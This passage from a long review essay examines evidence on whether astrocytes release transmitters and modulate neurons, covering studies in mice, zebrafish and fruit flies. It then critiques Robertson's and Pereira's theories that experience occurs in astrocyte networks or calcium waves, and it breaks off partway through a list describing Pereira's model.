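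ATP acts mainly through adenosine, the chemical whose receptors caffeine blocks. Enzymes on the outside of cells produce adenosine by removing ATP's phosphate groups. When adenosine binds to A1 receptors on an axon ending, the ending releases less transmitter.

An astrocyte may be able to both strengthen and weaken the same synapses. *Astrocyte Heterogeneity in Regulation of Synaptic Activity* describes experiments in which one pattern of stimulation led hippocampal astrocytes to release glutamate, which strengthened synapses, and another led the astrocytes to release ATP, which weakened the synapses.

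### The dispute over gliotransmission

In the same year as the D-serine experiment, Agulhon and colleagues published results that seemed to contradict it. They used one line of genetically altered mice to increase a major form of calcium signaling in astrocytes and another to abolish it. Neither change affected excitatory transmission or synaptic plasticity, according to UNC School of Medicine's summary, *Dr. Ken McCarthy's Lab Publishes in Science*. Eight years later, two members of that team, Fiacco and McCarthy (2018), made a broader case against gliotransmission in *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur*. They accept that experimenters can make astrocytes release transmitters, but deny that neuronal activity triggers this release under normal conditions.

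Their case relies partly on how researchers stimulate astrocytes. To raise calcium more naturally than electric shock does, the McCarthy laboratory gave astrocytes a foreign receptor, MrgA1, which starts the same chain of reactions inside the cell as many of the astrocytes' own receptors. Activating MrgA1 raised calcium but hardly changed excitatory transmission in hippocampal slices. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* cites another study in which using light to release calcium directly inside astrocytes triggered glutamate release, but activating MrgA1 or either of two native astrocyte receptors did not. If astrocytes release glutamate only in response to the cruder method, direct calcium release, the effect may be an artifact of that method.

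In *Gliotransmission*, their reply to Fiacco and McCarthy, Savtchouk and Volterra argue that activating MrgA1 does not imitate natural calcium signals either. It keeps calcium high throughout much of the astrocyte for minutes, whereas most natural signals are brief, local and out of step with one another. They cite evidence that calcium oscillations cause repeated episodes of transmitter release, while a single long rise causes only one. This may explain why activating MrgA1 had no effect. But if release depends so heavily on the pattern of calcium, experiments that trigger release with electric shocks or bursts of light are also weak evidence for what happens naturally.

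Researchers also dispute whether astrocytes have the machinery to release glutamate from vesicles. A cell must first fill the vesicles with glutamate, using a protein called a vesicular glutamate transporter, or VGLUT. Surveys of gene activity found little sign of VGLUTs in astrocytes. Earlier evidence for them came largely from antibodies, which can stick to the wrong protein, as *Lack of Evidence for Vesicular Glutamate Transporter Expression in Mouse Astrocytes* points out. Savtchouk and Volterra cite electron microscopy and single-cell tests that did find the transporters. A survey that pools many astrocytes could easily miss a gene that only a few of them use.

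There were also doubts about which cells the experiments had altered. Some of the best evidence came from mice in which researchers had blocked vesicle release, supposedly only in astrocytes. Sloan and Barres (2014), in *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, drew attention to new work showing that the genetic change might also have reached other cells, so the altered behavior of the mice could have come from neurons. Savtchouk and Volterra say that later studies confirmed that the change was specific to astrocytes.

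Indirect signs of release have proved unreliable too. Researchers had treated slow inward currents in neurons as a signature of glutamate from astrocytes, but *Functional Astrocyte Heterogeneity and Implications for Their Role in Shaping Neurotransmission* cites a later study that found no link between these currents and astrocyte activity. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* offers a possible compromise in which calcium causes release only together with other factors, such as inflammatory molecules, that healthy tissue may not contain in sufficient amounts. Gliotransmission would then be real but mostly confined to injury and disease.

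### What deleting IP3R2 removes and spares

The other main argument against gliotransmission comes from mice without IP3R2, the channel through which most calcium leaves the astrocyte's internal store. If this calcium triggers transmitter release, deleting the channel should change how synapses behave. In hippocampal slices from these mice, excitatory transmission and LTP were normal.

The strength of this argument depends on how much calcium signaling the deletion removes. The deletion nearly eliminates whole-cell calcium rises. But Savtchouk and Volterra point out that it spares most of the fast, local signals in the astrocyte's fine processes, which early studies missed. Other types of IP3 receptor may supply some of the calcium for these signals. The fine processes are the parts of the astrocyte closest to synapses, so the deletion spares the signals best placed to affect synapses. The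 mice also keep their glutamate transporters and potassium channels.

Both experiments from 2010 may therefore be correct. LTP disappeared when Henneberger and colleagues held calcium steady whatever its source, but survived when Agulhon and colleagues removed only the calcium that depends on IP3R2. LTP at these synapses might need local calcium signals in astrocytes but not whole-cell rises. Savtchouk and Volterra also suggest that the contribution of astrocytes varies with the circuit and the form of LTP.

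If a mouse without IP3R2 learns or explores normally, this suggests that it can do so without whole-cell calcium rises, but it may still need other astrocytic calcium signals. An animal that has lacked the channel since conception may also have developed other ways to do what the channel normally does. If a mouse without the channel behaves abnormally, experimenters have to check that the cause lies in astrocytes, unless they deleted the channel only there.

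### Astrocytes that release glutamate

Researchers have answered some of these objections with better genetic methods. de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, tested the idea that only some astrocytes release glutamate. They combined eight datasets of gene activity in single cells or nuclei from the mouse brain and sorted the hippocampal astrocytes into nine groups. One group expressed genes for filling vesicles with glutamate and releasing it, along with the genes typical of astrocytes. They found a corresponding group in human hippocampal data.

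To see whether such cells release glutamate, the team gave astrocytes in the mouse dentate gyrus a protein that glows when glutamate is present outside the cell and an engineered receptor that responds to a synthetic drug. They also used blockers to prevent neurons from releasing glutamate. The drug raised calcium in every astrocyte in which they measured it, but in the glutamate experiment only 9 of 24 astrocytes showed reliable glutamate signals. These signals lasted less than a second and came from particular spots on the cell.

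When the team deleted the gene for VGLUT1, the main transporter that fills vesicles with glutamate in the hippocampus, only 3 of 23 astrocytes responded, and those responses were smaller. This is strong evidence that the glutamate came from vesicles in the astrocytes. The researchers then applied a drug that activates P2Y1, a receptor that astrocytes naturally have. Six of 18 cells released glutamate, but none of 20 did after the team deleted the receptor from astrocytes.

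The team also analyzed gene activity in 20 of the astrocytes whose glutamate release they had tested. From gene activity alone, they correctly identified three of the four cells that had released glutamate (75 percent) and 14 of the 16 that had not (88 percent). The match is encouraging, but the sample is small. The team also chose a part of the hippocampus where they expected glutamate-releasing astrocytes to be common, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

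None of these stimulation experiments shows that ordinary neuronal activity makes astrocytes release glutamate. In awake mice, 3 of 11 astrocytes in the visual cortex responded to acetylcholine, but the researchers had applied it themselves. The deletion experiments are more informative on this point because they show what happens when otherwise untreated astrocytes can no longer fill their vesicles normally. Synapses near an astrocyte without VGLUT1 showed less LTP than synapses about 200 micrometers away, near an unaltered astrocyte. Mice with the deletion learned to fear a place where they had received electric shocks, but showed less fear than control mice when returned there the next day.

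These findings weaken the claim that astrocytes lack the machinery for release. They also show that the effects of astrocytic glutamate are hard to predict. Deleting VGLUT1 gave mice more seizures after they received a seizure-inducing drug, although less glutamate might be expected to cause fewer seizures. In the substantia nigra, a midbrain region involved in movement, the main transporter is VGLUT2, and deleting it from astrocytes increased the excitatory input to neurons. Glutamate from astrocytes there seems to act on receptors that make neurons release less glutamate.

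### Norepinephrine at mouse synapses

In May 2025, *Science* published three papers on how astrocytes respond to norepinephrine and related chemicals. Norepinephrine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that alters how whole circuits respond rather than carrying a specific signal from one neuron to the next. Neuroscientists had long assumed that it works mainly by binding to neurons.

In an early version of *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Thomas Papouin's group tested this assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus. As expected, adding norepinephrine weakened excitatory synapses because the axon endings released glutamate less often. Norepinephrine from the slice's own axons had the same effect, but smaller. To show this, the researchers made axons from the locus coeruleus sensitive to light and stimulated them once per second.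 Synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes after the light went off.

The effect required the α1A receptor, which both neurons and astrocytes can make, so the team deleted its gene from one cell type at a time. Norepinephrine weakened synapses as much as before when they targeted neurons, reaching almost 90 percent of them. When they targeted astrocytes, reaching 76 percent in the relevant layer, norepinephrine no longer raised astrocytic calcium or weakened the synapses.

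A DNA test suggested that both deletions were incomplete. The intact gene had fallen by only 46 percent in the targeted neurons and 37 percent in the targeted astrocytes, compared with cells that the treatment had not reached. The result in neurons is therefore open to doubt on its own, since the remaining receptors might have been enough to produce the effect. The result in astrocytes is harder to dismiss. The neurons in those slices should have kept their receptors, yet norepinephrine had no effect on the synapses, so receptors on neurons were not sufficient, at least in these conditions. The published version, *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*, calls the effect "completely independent" of neuronal receptors, which is a stronger claim than an incomplete deletion could establish by itself.

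Lefton and colleagues also blocked calcium rises in astrocytes while leaving the receptor in place. One method reduced the calcium response to norepinephrine by 75 percent, and synapses then weakened only 21 percent as much as usual. Two other methods with different mechanisms gave similar results. The researchers preferred to attribute the remaining 20 to 30 percent of the effect to calcium that their methods had failed to block, rather than to norepinephrine acting directly on neurons. That explanation fits the finding that deleting the receptor from astrocytes eliminated the effect.

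The signal from astrocyte to neuron was adenosine. Norepinephrine had no effect on synapses when the team blocked A1 receptors, destroyed adenosine with an enzyme, or used mice that lack the enzyme for the last step in making adenosine from ATP. Adding adenosine directly still weakened the synapses of those mice, so the synapses could respond normally. Reducing A1 receptors on the neurons sending signals across these synapses cut the effect of norepinephrine by 59 percent, but reducing them on the receiving neurons did not.

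This result is a problem for both sides of the older dispute. Norepinephrine raises calcium throughout the astrocyte, much as activating MrgA1 does and through a similar chain of reactions, yet it weakened synapses in the same part of the hippocampus where activating MrgA1 had almost no effect. Fiacco and McCarthy need to explain why one receptor of this kind works, while Savtchouk and Volterra can no longer explain the MrgA1 result simply by saying that large calcium rises are ineffective. The difference may depend on where the receptors are on the cell or how long calcium stays high, but these experiments don't directly support either explanation.

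### Giving up in zebrafish

Misha Ahrens's group studied larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent enough to film activity across the brain. The fish have radial astroglia, cells similar to the astrocytes of mammals. For *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025), the researchers held each fish still in a gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it. The stripes made the fish swim, and normally the stripes' motion changed as if each stroke had carried the fish forward. When the researchers switched off this feedback, so that swimming had no visible effect, the fish first swam harder, then stopped for tens of seconds.

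The group's earlier work had implicated the astroglia. Calcium built up in these cells in step with a fish's attempts. Fish did not give up after the researchers disabled the astroglia with a laser, and they stopped at once when the researchers activated the cells artificially, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026). It remained unclear how the astroglia stopped the fish, since neurons control the swimming muscles.

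Chen and colleagues found that norepinephrine contributes to the two phases through different receptors. Propranolol, which blocks β receptors, reduced the initial burst of effort. Prazosin, which blocks α1 receptors and the calcium response of astroglia, left the burst unchanged but reduced the later passivity. A drug given to the whole fish affects many cells, so the team also made fish whose astroglia contained a pump that removes calcium. These fish stayed passive for less time but otherwise behaved like their siblings.

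When swimming was futile, calcium rose inside the astroglia, and ATP rose around them just afterward. Neurons could also have released the ATP, but their activity poorly predicted when it would rise, whereas a calcium rise in astroglia always came with a rise in ATP. Activating the astroglia raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons. Removing calcium from the astroglia suppressed the ATP rise.

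To test whether ATP causes passivity, the team gave fish an inactive form that ultraviolet light activates. The light is unpleasant and eventually makes untreated fish give up, but treated fish gave up sooner. As in mice, ATP worked by turning into adenosine. A drug that blocks the last step of this conversion reduced passivity in 16 fish given the drug, compared with 16 that were not. Adenosine activated neurons in the hindbrain that suppress swimming.

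The zebrafish experiments provide evidence from behaving animals, which the mouse slices cannot, but they do not replicate the mouse result exactly. In mice, adenosine acted on A1 receptors and weakened excitatory synapses. In zebrafish, adenosine excited neurons that inhibit movement, and blocking A2B receptors reduced passivity, whereas blocking A1 receptors did not. The two species share the sequence from norepinephrine to astroglial calcium, ATP and adenosine, but the final effect depends on which receptors the neurons have.

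### Opening a gate in fruit flies

Marc Freeman's group had described a similar sequence in fruit flies in 2016. Flies use tyramine and octopamine, which resemble norepinephrine. According to *More Than Mortar*, these chemicals let calcium into astrocytes, which then release a substance, possibly ATP, that inhibits nearby neurons through adenosine receptors. Larvae need this signaling to startle normally and to find their way by smell.

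The group's 2025 paper examined what makes astrocytes responsive. Kevin Guttenplan applied the fly versions of norepinephrine to dissected brains and tested the astrocytes with other transmitters. The cells responded to none of these transmitters before the treatment and to all of them afterward, Guttenplan told Quanta Magazine. According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*, astrocytes also became more sensitive to dopamine and in turn increased the activity of dopamine-releasing neurons, which larvae need in order to turn upright when placed on their side.

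These findings could help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Whether an astrocyte responds to a transmitter may depend on how aroused the animal is, or on whether a slice contains enough norepinephrine. In the mouse visual cortex, astrocytes' responses to light depend on norepinephrine in a similar way.

The gate may not be all-or-none across astrocytes, though. *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* reports that in living flies with action potentials blocked, glutamate raised calcium in some astrocytes, lowered it in others and did not change it in the rest. Tyramine and octopamine already present in the living brain might have opened the gate in some cells. Astrocytes may also differ in which signals they respond to.

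### How strong is the evidence for each route?

For basic functions, the best-supported routes are those that need no transmitter release. All sides in the dispute accept that neurons malfunction when astrocytes stop clearing potassium and glutamate. Researchers know less about how often astrocytes alter neuronal activity by changing the rate of clearance, rather than simply keeping up with that activity.

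Among the transmitters that astrocytes release, the evidence for an effect on neurons is now best for ATP that becomes adenosine. Experimenters have interrupted the sequence at several points, using drugs and genetic changes with different side effects, and have found related sequences in mice, fish and flies. The neuroscientist Douglas Fields, who took no part in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the experiments show "beyond a doubt" that astrocytes have a key role in neuromodulation. This seems fair for zebrafish but is a little too strong for mammals, because the mouse experiments used slices, most of them used norepinephrine that the researchers had added, and they examined only one kind of synapse in one region. Norepinephrine may act directly on neurons elsewhere, or change neuronal properties that the team did not measure.

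Glutamate release by some astrocytes is also likely. Its importance in an intact brain is less certain, because the best evidence there comes from deleting a gene for days or weeks, and other things may change in that time. The evidence for D-serine comes from slices, where LTP was lost after a change inside a single astrocyte and recovered when researchers added D-serine. This is convincing evidence that the synapses needed D-serine, and the astrocyte probably supplied it. But LTP survives the deletion of IP3R2, so researchers do not fully understand what controls the supply.

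### From affecting neurons to being part of experience

If all these routes operate in the human brain, then astrocytes modulate neurons and probably experience too, since experience depends on what neurons do. But this would not show that astrocytes are constituents of experience.

When Lefton and colleagues blocked the astrocytes' response to norepinephrine in mouse brain slices, they could still weaken the synapses by adding adenosine, which replaced the astrocytes' normal effect. The thought experiment about the red apple requires replacing every astrocytic effect at every synapse in this way. But added adenosine should weaken the synapses whether astrocytes are modulators or constituents, so the result does not favor either view.

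The zebrafish might seem to offer more support for the role reading. Their astroglia pass on a signal from norepinephrine, but they also appear to keep a running total on which the decision to stop depends. Calcium builds up over repeated attempts, and the fish stops after enough of them. A functionalist could argue that if this kind of accumulation helps make up an experience, such as a growing sense of futility, then the cells that perform it are constituents of the experience.

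But a cell or organ can accumulate something and signal the result without being part of the experience that follows. As the bladder fills, receptors in its wall signal how full it is, which produces an increasingly strong urge to urinate, yet few people would say that the urge is partly in the bladder. Treating astroglia differently requires a theory of which accumulating processes are part of experience and which only send signals that affect it. Being inside the skull is not enough to justify the difference, because blood vessels are there too.

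The experiment also leaves open whether a larval zebrafish feels anything when it gives up, because it measured swimming rather than feeling. A simple control system could also increase its effort for a while and then stop to save energy, so the behavior doesn't establish the switch from hope to hopelessness that Quanta Magazine describes.

The dispute over gliotransmission matters more to the role reading than to the property reading. If astrocytes had no effect on neurons beyond housekeeping, they could hardly be modulators in any interesting sense, and the role reading would lose most of its appeal. The property reading would be unaffected, because someone can believe that a feeling is a calcium wave whether or not the wave releases any transmitter. For the same reason, the discovery that astrocytes release ATP does not support that belief.

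## Robertson's proposal that experience occurs in the astrocyte network

James Robertson, an independent researcher, proposes that conscious experience occurs in the astrocyte network and that neurons supply it with signals. Earlier writers on glia made more limited claims. According to Robertson, Galambos (1961) argued that glia are essential to memory and to innate and learned behavior, partly because the electrical activity of neurons could not account for behavior organized over hours or years. In *Reflections on the conceptual origins of neuron–glia interactions* (2007), Galambos described the idea as glia and neurons working together to produce behavior, which leaves open where experience occurs.

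Antanitus proposed a more specific role for astrocytes in *A Theory of Cortical Neuron-Astrocyte Interaction* (1998). He suggested that a calcium wave in an astrocyte draws calcium out of the narrow gaps at the synapses the astrocyte surrounds, so that arriving action potentials release less transmitter. When the wave ends, calcium returns to all the gaps at once and the synapses start releasing transmitter together. Gap junctions extend this control to groups of astrocytes. Antanitus suggested that a blow to the head can knock a person out without visible injury because it sets off calcium waves unrelated to sensory input. In his theory, astrocytes are modulators, because the sensory information lies in the pattern of synchronized synapses. The timing is also a problem for the theory, because calcium in cultured astrocytes oscillates several times a minute, but Antanitus uses such oscillations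 to explain a seizure rhythm of three cycles per second.

### The binding argument

When someone watches a red ball roll past, cells in one part of her visual cortex respond mainly to its color and cells in another mainly to its motion. Yet she sees a single ball that is both red and moving. Neuroscientists call the question of how the brain combines such features the binding problem, and Robertson's argument starts from it. As Robertson (2025), in *The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness*, develops it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

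1. The cortex splits sensory information into separate streams, whose signals also arrive at different times.
2. Experience is unified.
3. No group of neurons brings the streams back together.
4. Astrocytes combine signals from the many synapses in their territories.
5. Gap junctions join the astrocytes of the neocortex into one network, which carries signals fast enough for conscious perception.
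6. Therefore, experience occurs in the astrocyte network.

To support premise 3, Robertson quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that no cell or group of cells stands out anatomically or functionally as the center of the whole brain. Robertson proposes that the astrocyte network is this center.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions: that a unified experience requires a single place or medium in which the signals come together, and that the astrocyte network is the only medium available. Someone who accepts the first could still prefer another candidate, such as the brain's electromagnetic field.

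### From calcium waves to voltage

Robertson first proposed in 2002 that astrocytes bind sensory information into consciousness and store memories. He still locates experience in astrocytes, but his account of what happens there has changed. Critics objected that calcium waves are too slow for conscious perception. Alfredo Pereira nevertheless built his own theory on them, while Robertson looked for a different mechanism.

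*Astrocyte domains and the three-dimensional and seamless expression of consciousness* (Robertson, 2013) emphasizes the shape of the network, in which billions of astrocyte territories fit together to fill the cortex. *The Gliocentric Brain* (Robertson, 2018) places experience in the gap junctions, channels that cluster in orderly arrays Robertson describes as nearly crystalline. In his account, a conscious moment occurs when synaptic activity activates these arrays, and a memory forms when they become fully crystalline. How long they stay that way determines whether the memory is brief or lasting.

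In the 2025 version, experience is electrical and arises across the whole network within hundreds of milliseconds. Calcium signals now serve to store memories, probably through epigenetic changes, which are chemical changes that affect how a cell uses its genes without altering the genes. Robertson thinks synapses cannot store long-term memories because cells replace the molecules in synapses within minutes or hours. But a structure can outlast its parts, as a scar persists while the skin replaces its cells. If rapid turnover ruled out storage, it would also count against the gap junctions of the 2018 version, since Robertson describes their clusters as constantly changing in shape and number.

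Replacing a carrier that proved too slow is reasonable, but each new carrier needs its own evidence. The binding argument cannot provide it, because the reasoning about separate streams and a single experience would point to the astrocyte network whatever was moving through it.

### Does unity require a single place?

Neurons could still link the sensory streams even if no area of the brain collects them all, because areas of the cortex send axons to one another. Robertson himself mentions the more than 200 million axons that connect the two hemispheres. Neurons that respond to color can influence neurons that respond to motion, and both can influence what a person says and remembers. Someone who attributes experience to neurons can argue that this mutual influence unifies it, without the results having to meet in one place.

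The demand for a single place may come from confusing what an experience presents with how the brain produces it. For someone to see the color and the motion as belonging to one ball at one moment, her brain must register that they belong together, but the events that register this don't have to happen in one place or at one time. Similarly, someone keeping a diary can record that two things happened at noon by describing them on different pages and on different days.

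Moving the problem to astrocytes doesn't solve it either. Signals about color and signals about motion would reach different astrocytes in different parts of the cortex, so we would still have to explain what makes them parts of one experience. Robertson answers that the astrocytes are connected, but connection alone can't be enough. By his own account, the network extends into the cerebellum and spinal cord, and its cells also connect to oligodendrocytes and blood vessels. If belonging to one connected tissue made events part of one experience, events in the spinal cord would be part of it too. To exclude them, Robertson would have to say which kind of interaction between cells unifies experience, and neurons might interact that way too.

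### Seamless tissue and seamless experience

Robertson also argues from a resemblance between the astrocyte network and consciousness. Astrocyte territories form a three-dimensional structure without gaps, and he considers it evident that consciousness is also three-dimensional and seamless. He concludes that the astrocyte structure provides the matrix for consciousness.

But a brain process need not share the properties of the experience it produces. Nothing in the brain turns green when someone looks at grass. Vision can seem smooth despite a gap in its input. Each retina has a spot with no light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, yet a person who closes one eye sees no hole. Some experiences, such as the smell of coffee or a bad mood, are also not three-dimensional in any obvious sense.

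Robertson (2018) compares consciousness to a film screen with quintillions of gap junctions as its pixels, and attributes the fine detail of our vision to their number. However, visual detail is limited by what the eyes send to the brain, and each optic nerve has only about a million fibers, so extra pixels can't restore detail that is missing from the signal. The comparison is also an incomplete explanation of experience, because a screen shows a picture only to someone who looks at it. If the activity of the gap junctions is itself the experience, no viewer is needed, but we still need to know why this activity is an experience.

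### A signal across a bridge of astrocytes

Robertson's case for fast electrical signaling relies heavily on one experiment with cultured cells. In *Electrophysiological In Vitro Study of Long‐Range Signal Transmission by Astrocytic Networks* (2023), Hastings, Yu and colleagues tested whether astrocytes alone can carry a signal from one group of neurons to another. They grew human neurons, made from stem cells, alongside rat astrocytes in each of two wells, separated by a barrier that axons could not cross. They laid a gel densely packed with rat astrocytes over the barrier, forming a bridge about 8 millimeters long. They applied bursts of electrical pulses to one well for two seconds. During the next 30 seconds, neurons in the other well fired more often. In a control experiment with no cells in the gel or in the stimulated well, firing did not change significantly.

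The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.008, with 79 electrodes). The test treated the electrodes as independent, but they belonged to only four devices, and electrodes in the same well record from the same small culture. The p-value therefore overstates the strength of the evidence. The control lacked both the stimulated cells and the astrocytes in the gel, so it cannot rule out that a chemical from the stimulated cells spread through the gel. This is unlikely, though, because a chemical would need hours to diffuse across 8 millimeters.

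Robertson describes the signal as electrical. Hastings and colleagues say they do not know whether it was electrical or consisted of fast calcium events that their dyes could not reveal. They also did not establish that the signal passed through gap junctions. They estimate that it traveled at 2.7 to 16 millimeters per second. The calcium waves they could see moved at 40 to 70 micrometers per second and would have taken about two to three minutes to cross the bridge, so a faster process was probably involved.

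Even at 16 millimeters per second, a signal would take more than 600 milliseconds to travel one centimeter, about 60 times as long as an action potential takes in a fairly slow axon. The speed estimate includes any delay before the astrocytes affected the neurons, so the signal itself may have traveled faster. But the experiment does not support Robertson's statement that conduction in the network is "as rapid as that of neural networks."

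Single electrical pulses and the neurons' own spontaneous bursts produced no detectable response across the bridge, which is at least as troublesome for Robertson's theory. Hastings and colleagues suggest that the network may respond only to strong stimulation, although their method may also have missed weaker effects. They find the first possibility compatible with Robertson's theory, in which the network would integrate strong sensory signals. But people also see faint stars and hear whispers, and a mechanism that needs intense activity could hardly account for those experiences.

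### Sharing a voltage

Robertson also appeals to measurements of voltage. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, which in a resting astrocyte is about −80 millivolts. Current passes between coupled astrocytes more easily than it leaks out through their membranes, so the cells tend toward the same voltage. Physiologists call such a network isopotential.

*Approaches to Study Gap Junctional Coupling* describes how researchers test for this and dates the first demonstration to 2016. Researchers use a fine glass tube to replace the potassium in one astrocyte with sodium. If the cell were isolated, its voltage should rise to about zero. Coupled neighbors keep the voltage closer to its normal value, and the stronger the coupling, the closer it stays. *Ca2+-dependent rapid uncoupling of astrocytes upon brief metabolic stress* applies the same principle to astrocytes in the neocortex.

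Robertson infers that the astrocytes of the entire neocortex behave electrically as one unit. A test on one cell measures the influence of the cells around it, so it doesn't show that the whole neocortex is coupled. *Impaired Volume Regulation and Electrophysiology of Astrocytes In Situ* reports that a tracer placed in one astrocyte of the mouse visual cortex reached about 109 neighbors in half an hour. This is a local group of cells, and Robertson's proposal requires a signal that links distant areas, such as the visual and auditory cortex. However, voltage and the tracer may not spread the same distance, so the tracer result doesn't set a limit on how far the electrical signal reaches.

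One region communicates with another only if a change in the first causes a change in the second. Finding the same voltage in both would not be enough to show this. Astrocytes keep similar concentrations of potassium inside them, so two of them can both rest near −80 millivolts without being connected.

Coupling makes such changes smaller. Suppose that an input would shift the voltage of an isolated astrocyte by 10 millivolts. If the current instead spreads evenly over *N* similar cells, each shifts by roughly

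10 millivolts / *N*

With 110 cells, the shift is about 0.09 millivolts. With five billion, roughly the number of astrocytes in a human neocortex, it is two trillionths of a volt. In reality the current would spread unevenly, so the cells nearest the input would shift more than this and distant cells less. Voltage also fades over a short distance in an astrocyte, which suggests that such changes stay local. Many inputs at once would have a larger effect, but they would also blend together.

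### One voltage, many contents

The blending matters because experience has many contents at once. Someone at a concert sees the stage, hears a violin and feels the seat beneath her. If her astrocytes all share one voltage at any moment, these contents can't correspond to different voltages in different parts of the network.

They could correspond to a pattern over time. The air pressure at a listener's ear also has only one value at each moment, yet its variation carries the sound of a whole orchestra. A single quantity can therefore carry a great deal of information if it varies quickly and precisely enough. But coupled astrocytes resist variation. *Membrane voltage multistability in coupled glial cells* describes how such networks swiftly restore nearly equal voltages after a disturbance.

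Robertson could say instead that the contents lie in local departures from the shared voltage, some in the visual cortex and others in the auditory cortex. This fits the physiology better, since local departures occur. But the contents would then be in separate places, which was supposed to be the problem with neurons. If links between cells can unite separate contents in the astrocyte network, Robertson would need to explain why axons cannot unite contents held in different neurons.

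The shared voltage also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that it helps astrocytes take up potassium. When an astrocyte takes up potassium, its voltage rises, which makes it harder for more to enter. Coupled neighbors hold the voltage down, so the uptake can continue. *Microglia maintain the normal structure and function of the hippocampal astrocyte network* calls the shared voltage a crucial mechanism for controlling potassium outside the cells. In *Epileptiform Neuronal Discharges Impair Astrocyte Syncytial Isopotentiality in Acute Hippocampal Slices*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) likewise describe it as a feature of the whole astrocyte system that helps regulate the brain's internal environment more efficiently.

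A direct test of Robertson's theory would be to disconnect the astrocytes. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* notes that researchers can already delete one or both of the main gap-junction proteins, connexin 30 and connexin 43, from the astrocytes of mice. Robertson believes that the network directs behavior as well as hosting experience, so it would be strong evidence against his theory if mice still explored and learned normally when their cortical astrocytes no longer shared signals. Impaired behavior would be less informative, because the same proteins help maintain normal transmission at synapses. Maps of the astrocyte network could help researchers decide where to disconnect it. A map that joined distant regions would show that a route exists, but not how quickly signals travel along it or what they carry.

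### Mice with human astrocytes

Robertson regards a 2013 study by Han and colleagues as the most conclusive evidence so far. Han's group transplanted human glial precursor cells into newborn mice with suppressed immune systems. By the time the mice were adults, many of these cells had become human astrocytes, which kept their large size and strong calcium signaling. The mice learned faster than ordinary mice in fear conditioning, in which an animal learns to expect a shock, and on three memory tests that involve the hippocampus.

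Robertson reasons that consciousness is the basis of learning and of declarative memory (memory for facts and events), so the mice were probably "more conscious". Even if this kind of learning does require consciousness, learning better doesn't necessarily mean being more conscious, just as reading faster doesn't necessarily mean having a brighter lamp. People with severe amnesia learn very few new facts but are still conscious.

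It is also unclear whether "more conscious" means that the mice were more alert, had more vivid experiences, or were aware of more things at once. Learning tests can't distinguish any of these from an improvement in memory alone. Han and colleagues also reported stronger synaptic plasticity, which could explain the better learning. In that case, the human astrocytes would have acted as modulators that helped the mouse neurons change their connections, and the result would give no reason to place the animals' experience in the transplanted cells.

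### When surgeons divide the hemispheres

The corpus callosum is the large bundle of axons that joins the left and right hemispheres. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry studied patients after surgeons had cut it. He proposed that each hemisphere then has its own consciousness, although the right one is harder to detect because the right hemisphere does not speak. Robertson accepts this interpretation. He concludes that full consciousness requires very fast exchange between the hemispheres and calls the corpus callosum a binding structure.

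Cutting the corpus callosum interrupts both astrocyte and axon connections, so the effects of the surgery don't favor astrocytes over axons. If anything, axons are the better explanation, since they are known to carry rapid signals between the hemispheres. But if axons are the explanation, then neurons can bind separate activities into one experience, which Robertson's argument denies.

Sperry's interpretation may even count against the theory. The surgery leaves the hemispheres connected through the tissue beneath them, and Robertson holds that the astrocyte network extends well beyond the cortex. If astrocytes in that tissue still link the two sides, the patient has one connected network but, according to Sperry, two streams of consciousness. Robertson could reply that the remaining link is too weak or too slow to unify consciousness, but then unity would depend on how well signals pass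 between the two sides, not just on whether the network is connected.

### The referees and a weaker claim

The publisher released the referee reports on *The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness* with Robertson's replies. One referee questioned his statement that lactate rises during sleep, because several studies had found that it falls, especially in non-REM sleep. Robertson pointed to a new article on astrocytes and sleep in reply, and the statement remained in the published paper. The other referee wrote that the discussion sometimes overstated the evidence and made strong claims without enough qualification or detail about mechanisms. Robertson rewrote the abstract, changed the title and added illustrations, but said that the body of the paper was otherwise unchanged. This referee then had no further objections. Neither referee asked about two issues in the electrical part of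 the theory, namely whether the bridge experiment supported the speed he claimed and how a shared voltage could carry different contents.

The abstract became more cautious between preprint and publication. In the preprint, *The Syncytial Theory of Consciousness* (2025), Robertson wrote that the bridge experiment "strongly supports" the network as a structure for fast long-range signaling. The published abstract describes the network as "theoretically capable" of binding all functional areas of the brain in time. The published wording is closer to the evidence, but it still assumes the speed that the experiment did not show.

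Robertson also quotes Yves Agid and Pierre Magistretti, whose book *Glial Man* (2021) defends a more modest view. They consider astrocytes "likely a necessary, if not sufficient, condition" for explaining consciousness. Even someone who thinks that experience consists entirely of neuronal activity can accept this, because neurons depend on astrocytes for housekeeping, and that makes astrocytes necessary as an enabling condition.

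## Pereira's proposal that astrocytic calcium waves carry feeling

Alfredo Pereira Jr., a philosopher of science at São Paulo State University in Brazil, and the physiologist Fábio Furlan also give astrocytes a central place in consciousness. In *On the role of synchrony for neuron-astrocyte interactions and perceptual conscious processing* (2009), they started from Robertson's view that conscious processing ends in astrocytes and asked how information gets there from neurons. Pereira later proposed that neurons supply the content of an experience and astrocytes supply the feeling.

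### From synchronized neurons to a felt response

Suppose that a woman unexpectedly sees an old friend on a train platform. According to the model, her brain then goes through the following steps:

1. Neurons in different areas encode the friend's face, his voice and her memories of him. Their combined currents produce local field potentials, changes of voltage in the fluid around large groups of neurons.
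2. Many of these groups synchronize, so that their voltages rise and fall together. They release more glutamate onto astrocytes at the same moments, and their electric fields add up.
3. The glutamate and the fields trigger calcium rises in astrocytes in many places and shape the size of each rise from moment to moment.
4. The small rises combine into one large-scale wave, which brings together what the separate groups of neurons encoded.
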